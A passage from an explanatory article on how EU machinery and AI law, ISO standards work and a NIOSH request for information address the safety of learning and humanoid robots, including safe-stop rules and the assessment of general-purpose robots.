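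The requirements are moving to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting. Incident reports would be especially useful because existing injury records rarely identify the software involved.

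*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, says that the protection has been relocated rather than dropped. That fairly describes the law's aim, but the Commission still has to write the rules. EUROGIP's *Community news* (2026) notes that their effectiveness will depend on the content of the delegated acts. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, reports that the change for machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

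From 20 January 2027 until the new rules are in place, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's existing provisions on self-evolving behavior. EUROGIP reported in July 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI were available under the Regulation. In the meantime, companies may use standards developed for the AI Act, where they exist.

The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. The Act's definition includes components whose failure would endanger people, even if safety is not their purpose. AI used only for automation or better performance does not normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health or safety (Article 6(1a) and (1b)).

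A sorting policy without a safety filter could be a safety component under the AI Act. There is a stronger case for exempting a policy behind a reliable filter, because the filter protects people when the policy fails. But high-risk status under Article 6(1) also depends on whether third-party assessment is required, and the Machinery Regulation does not require it for a policy with no safety function. Even an unfiltered policy may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although the machine as a whole must still be safe.

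### Robots that balance

Some ordinary rules for stopping a machine are hard to apply to a humanoid. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to cut the energy supply to the motors once the machine has come to a normal stop (section 1.2.4.1). A humanoid that balances on two legs would then fall.

The law lets a machine keep its power during a stop if it needs to for operational reasons and it monitors and maintains the stop (section 1.2.4.2). An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary (section 1.2.4.3). A humanoid could therefore kneel before it switches off. But a power failure must not create a hazard either (section 1.2.6), so the robot would need enough reserve power to kneel, or a mechanical design that lets it collapse gently.

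ISO is addressing this gap in its ISO 25785-1 project, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Such a standard will have to specify what counts as a safe stop for these robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

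On 23 November 2026, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked the public for information on humanoid robots in the workplace. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules. NIOSH asks, among other things, which hazards deserve the most attention, which safety controls should have priority, and what tests would show how safe the robots are under realistic conditions. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

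NIOSH points out that humanoids may run updatable or adaptable software, and that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer the questions this raises. The agency is still at an early stage of setting research priorities. In 2018, it asked for input on research into workplace robots more generally in its *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization*.

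### Do robots that learn need different rules?

One view is that the existing rules are sufficient because they limit speed, force and distance however the motion is chosen. An assessor who can't predict what the policy will do can assume the worst case, for example that every object is sharp. That would add the 0.8 seconds per part calculated earlier and cut output by 10%, from 514 to about 462 parts an hour, but most retraining would then require no new assessment of contact speed.

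This view has the advantage of not requiring anyone to understand the neural network. It also avoids imposing stricter rules on a learned policy than on a badly written conventional program that commands the same motion.

The opposing view is that a general-purpose robot can't be assessed by application, because it has no single application. Safe limits on speed, force and distance depend on what the robot is holding, where it is working and who is nearby. Some hazards also have little to do with motion. A robot carrying a cup of boiling water can scald someone at a speed that would be safe with an empty cup, and it could gently place a bottle of solvent next to a hot plate.

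Suppose a robot can handle 200 kinds of object in 20 places. If an assessor spends 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 combinations, the assessment takes 1,000 hours, and the next update may add more objects. Grouping the objects into ten hazard classes would reduce this to 50 hours. But someone would have to know that the classes are complete, and the robot would have to recognize which class an object belongs to.

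The Machinery Regulation describes a machine as an assembly "for a specific application", or one that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw (Article 3(1)). A robot sold for its ability to learn tasks nobody foresaw does not fit this description well. The Regulation also lists uncertainty in risk assessment methods for new technologies as one reason to require third-party assessment of machines with a serious inherent risk (Article 6(7)).

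The first view is more convincing when an assessor can name the most dangerous object and location in advance, which is usually possible for the sorting arm because its table has a known supply of parts. The second is more convincing for a robot that works throughout a warehouse or a home. In a home, the worst case might be a pan of hot oil above a child, and a robot that handled every object as if it were that dangerous could hardly do any work.

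Restricting the task would make a general-purpose robot easier to assess, but something has to enforce the restriction. If people's safety depends on a learned classifier that decides which objects the robot may pick up, the classifier may itself become a safety function that a notified body must assess. A simple metal sensor in the gripper could stop the arm in the block-sorting cell from carrying away a blade, but in a kitchen it could not distinguish a knife from a spoon.
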